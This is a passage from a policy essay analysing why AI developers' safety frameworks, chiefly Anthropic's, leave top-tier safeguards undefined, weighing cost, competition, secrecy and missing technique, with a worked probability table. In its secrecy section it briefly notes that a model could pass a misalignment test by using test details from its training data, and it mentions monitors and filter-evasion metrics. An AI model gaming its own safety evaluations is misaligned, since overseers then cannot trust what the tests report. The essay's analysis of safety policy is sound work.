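Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also complains that people treat any loosening of a promise as dishonourable, and says the rewrite took him a year of effort. If he is right about how people react to revised promises, a sensible company will make fewer promises, including ones it knows how to keep. This is probably the best argument that companies leave some tiers blank to keep their freedom of choice.

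Anthropic could easily have avoided this problem, though, by describing ASL-4 as a guess that it was free to change. It had already labelled its detailed plans for ASL-3 non-binding when it published them in October 2024.

### A cost that only collective action could justify

Anthropic expected to need help with the higher tiers. It had hoped that when its models crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade rivals and governments to act too, so that they could cooperate on safeguards too demanding for one company, such as making models highly resistant to misuse by states. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that this had not happened because its tests had not clearly shown whether models were dangerous, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and the higher requirements were very hard for any company to meet alone.

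Anthropic added that it could have dealt with the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This suggests that the company knew enough about what ASL-4 should require to tell an easy standard from an adequate one, but was unwilling to meet the adequate one while its rivals carried on.

Karnofsky says more bluntly that Anthropic's goals for models that could help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI research were "not close to achievable", because Anthropic had based them on what would make the risk low and not on what it could do. He thinks a company gets more done with a target it can reach. He doubts that such a policy will make any leading company slow down much on its own, and he expects that some of Anthropic's competitors would see a pause as their opportunity. But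 he names two ways to meet the security goal, a long pause or release only in very limited settings, and a company could write either into a framework today. The main obstacle to preventing theft therefore seems to be what the company would have to give up.

Waiting periods show the effect of a safeguard's burden more clearly, because waiting requires no new technique. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law should keep companies from using a much stronger model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. As a first step, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait proposed for everyone, though the company already knows how to wait longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research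 by about two weeks, and the longer wait by about two months.

High cost is a reason not to promise a safeguard, but a developer can still describe it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations don't bind Anthropic, so they could list every measure it believes would be enough, however expensive. They do not, and the test in them is still a "strong argument", which Anthropic has not defined.

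Karnofsky imagines a surge of political will in which governments ask Anthropic what regulation would make the risks low. He would propose something like the US system for approving medicines, in which the company must make its case on certain topics but chooses how to make it, rather than a list of alignment techniques and security controls. He writes that lists make sense where people understand well what should be on them, which he thinks is at least moderately true of ASL-3. For higher levels, "there's much less we can usefully say". In this imagined case governments have removed the cost, the competition and the political obstacles, and the tier is still blank. That is the best evidence in Anthropic's account that part of the gap is a lack of knowledge.

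Amodei is more optimistic, and believes that companies can build AI safely and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe operational excellence and moderate caution are enough, since otherwise Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it would make no sense. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for what comes next. Lifland also doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

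If Amodei is right, companies leave tiers blank mostly because filling them in takes effort and money, while his critics think companies could cooperate perfectly and still not know what to write. The record of affirmative cases supports the critics on misalignment. Amodei's view is easier to defend on theft, for which RAND and others have already listed measures.

### Whether acting together would fill the blank

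If cost is the obstacle, the natural remedy is a rule that binds every company. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, therefore think that Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They also list promises Anthropic could have made on its own with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of capability. Neither would have required a new technique, and the cost of the top-tier safeguards does not explain why Anthropic left these promises out.

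Anthropic has since moved in the direction they wanted. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited nuclear missiles, but gave few specifics. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which its chief executive, Amodei, published in September 2026, called for slower progress so that the prevention of risks "has time to keep up".

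Proposals to pace AI development also leave their methods unspecified. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, quote an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to put it into practice, which lets supporters claim benefits that might never appear and opponents attack plans that nobody has proposed.

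CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to two approaches. Governments could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or they could block the training and release of models that lack matching safeguards. He is more enthusiastic about blocking models, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. But a regulator would then have to decide which safeguards match the top tier, with no better methods than the companies have. Governments could limit computing power without making that judgement, which is a point in favour of a limit if the technique really is missing.

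### Fear that a threshold would force a pause

Anthropic's old policy required it to have matching safeguards in place or pause if it declared a model dangerous. Karnofsky reports that this affected how staff approached the evidence, because they knew that announcing a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account calls for some caution because he was arguing for removing the pause, but this pressure is also an awkward thing for an employee to admit.

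Fear of a pause explains a blank tier only indirectly, by making developers reluctant to say that a model has reached the tier. Leaving ASL-4 undefined did not protect Anthropic from a pause, because the 2023 policy halted training until the company had written the definition. But as long as no model officially reaches the tier, nobody has to finish writing the safeguards, and the blank can stay for years without causing a crisis.

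The order of events in 2026 is weak evidence that Anthropic found it easier to say it had crossed a threshold once it no longer had to pause. It removed its promise to pause two weeks after deciding, by an assessment more subjective than it would have liked, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. In November, nine days before its shares began trading, it announced that it had met its new threshold for automated research. But its models and pace of research had also advanced a great deal in those nine months, and that alone could account for the announcement.

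Anthropic then slowed down without being obliged to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and might delay it further. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently did not regard a short pause as a disaster, though one day's share price is weak evidence and they may have been reacting to something else.

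A short pause at a time the company chooses is much less drastic than the one Karnofsky feared, which might have lasted years. Lifland estimates that the delay to training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, though he suspects that his model understates the effect.

Williams and Freund see three courses that Anthropic could have taken when it rewrote its safety framework. It could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. That would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something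 in return. They think Anthropic was right to drop it, because an honest account of the constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still hold several of their original objections. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise, and that a Risk Report admitting to high risk and justifying going ahead will draw much less attention than a pause would. They expect some other companies to copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and they object that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They were less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Critics of the 2023 policy had reached a similar view for a different reason, that the undefined standard made the promise too easy to satisfy.

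### Secrecy

A company may know how it would protect a top-tier model but leave the safeguards unspecified because publishing details such as its network layout could help attackers. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had to balance transparency against the need to protect sensitive details.

The same document shows how much a company can disclose anyway. Anthropic described 17 kinds of control that it planned for ASL-3, from how it buys laptops to sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and announced that it would plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. If disclosing the bait was acceptable, a general description of the ASL-4 controls would hardly have been reckless. RAND has already published such descriptions up to SL5, so an attacker would learn little from Anthropic's.

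Secrecy is an even less plausible reason for leaving out a test of whether a model is misaligned, because knowing the required result would not help thieves. A model might use details of the test to pass it if its training data included them, but a developer could publish the required result and keep the questions secret.

A developer might also leave a tier blank to keep secret the standard its safeguards must meet. In November, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the release of new models because its filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop. Anthropic evidently had some standard in mind. It may be a number that the company prefers to keep private, or a judgement that its staff have never reduced to a number. Only someone with access to the company could tell which. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture whom Anthropic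 has recently given "employee-like access" to its models may be able to find out.

### What a blank should do to one's estimate

All these reasons make a blank more likely even when the developer has a technique. Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes.

Suppose that before reading a framework, someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the technique for its top tier is missing. Suppose also that developers leave the tier blank 90% of the time when they lack the technique, and 50% of the time, for other reasons, when they have it. Out of 100 such tiers, the technique is missing for 60, of which 54 are blank, and exists for 40, of which 20 are blank. The technique is therefore missing for 54 of the 74 blank tiers, so finding a blank raises the estimate from 60% to 73%.

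If the other reasons are weak, and developers that have the technique leave the tier blank only 10% of the time, then four of the 40 tiers where they have it would be blank. The technique would be missing for 54 of the 58 blank tiers, or 93%.

| Chance of a blank if the technique exists | Blank tiers without a technique, per 100 tiers | Blank tiers with one, per 100 tiers | Chance that the technique is missing, given a blank |
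|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 20 | 73% |
| 20% | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| 10% | 54 | 4 | 93% |

The argument at the start of this section assumes that the figure in the first column is zero, because a developer that knew of a safeguard would always write it down. The figure is above zero, but how far above is disputed and varies with the kind of document. In a binding policy, where every word may cost the company money, 50% seems fair. In a list of nonbinding recommendations, a developer has much less reason to hold back, so something like 20% might be better, and a blank there should move the estimate further toward missing technique.

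Blanks at several companies are weaker evidence of a missing technique than their number suggests, because the reasons for them are related. If three developers had left their top tiers blank for unrelated reasons, and all three blanks concerned the same technique, the figures in the first row would raise the estimate from 60% to about 90%. But many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund note, and all of them are competing with one another. A second and third blank may be copied from the first or result from the same competitive pressure, in which case they add almost no evidence.

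### Tiers filled without a new technique

A developer can get rid of a blank in several ways that involve no new ability to make a model safe, so it would be a mistake to treat a blank's disappearance as progress without checking how it happened.

The simplest way to fill a blank tier without new technique is to write a weak standard. Anthropic said it could have written one for ASL-4, and the 2023 critics had more or less drafted it. OpenAI is free to write a Critical standard that its models already meet. Outside review makes this harder, but perhaps not by much. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case, "even in theory", that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue.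 Westover expects companies to continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. Such a system would fill every blank with a requirement for an approved safety case without improving the technique.

A policy can also state a precise number without a method behind it. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests that would give warning with a sixfold margin of effective compute. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anyone scoring the 2023 policy would have credited the company with a technique it did not have.

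Developers can move the threshold instead. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its two capability levels for automated research with a single one, close to the higher of the two. Williams and Freund point out that this dropped its promise to make an affirmative case at the lower level, AI R&D-4. The timing looks bad because Anthropic was struggling to place its latest model below AI R&D-4. But Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic still publishes reports that contain much of what an affirmative case would. However, it is no longer obliged to make that case for a model able to replace junior researchers.

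Developers can also narrow the danger a tier covers, as Anthropic did when it removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security in the same month that it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Or they can delete the tier, as OpenAI did with persuasion and Google did with models that defeat their monitors. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds in February 2026, without explaining why. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic had come to think such a catastrophe unlikely. If so, the deletion was reasonable and unrelated to safeguards.

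Techniques can improve without any change to a tier. Anthropic built its automated attacker to meet a Roadmap goal, and no threshold or required safeguard changed when the company finished it. The wording of a framework can also change when the technique hasn't. Telling whether a technique has improved requires a measured result, such as the number of hours attackers need to get past a filter.

The invented figures also apply to filled tiers. In the first row of the table, developers have filled in six of the 60 tiers for which they have no technique and 20 of the 40 for which they have one, so finding a tier filled in lowers the chance that the technique is missing from 60% to 23%. If developers are more willing to write weak standards, and fill in 30% of the tiers for which they have no technique, the chance falls only to 47%. A blank tier is then weaker evidence too, raising the chance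 to 68% instead of 73%, because fewer of the tiers without a technique are blank.
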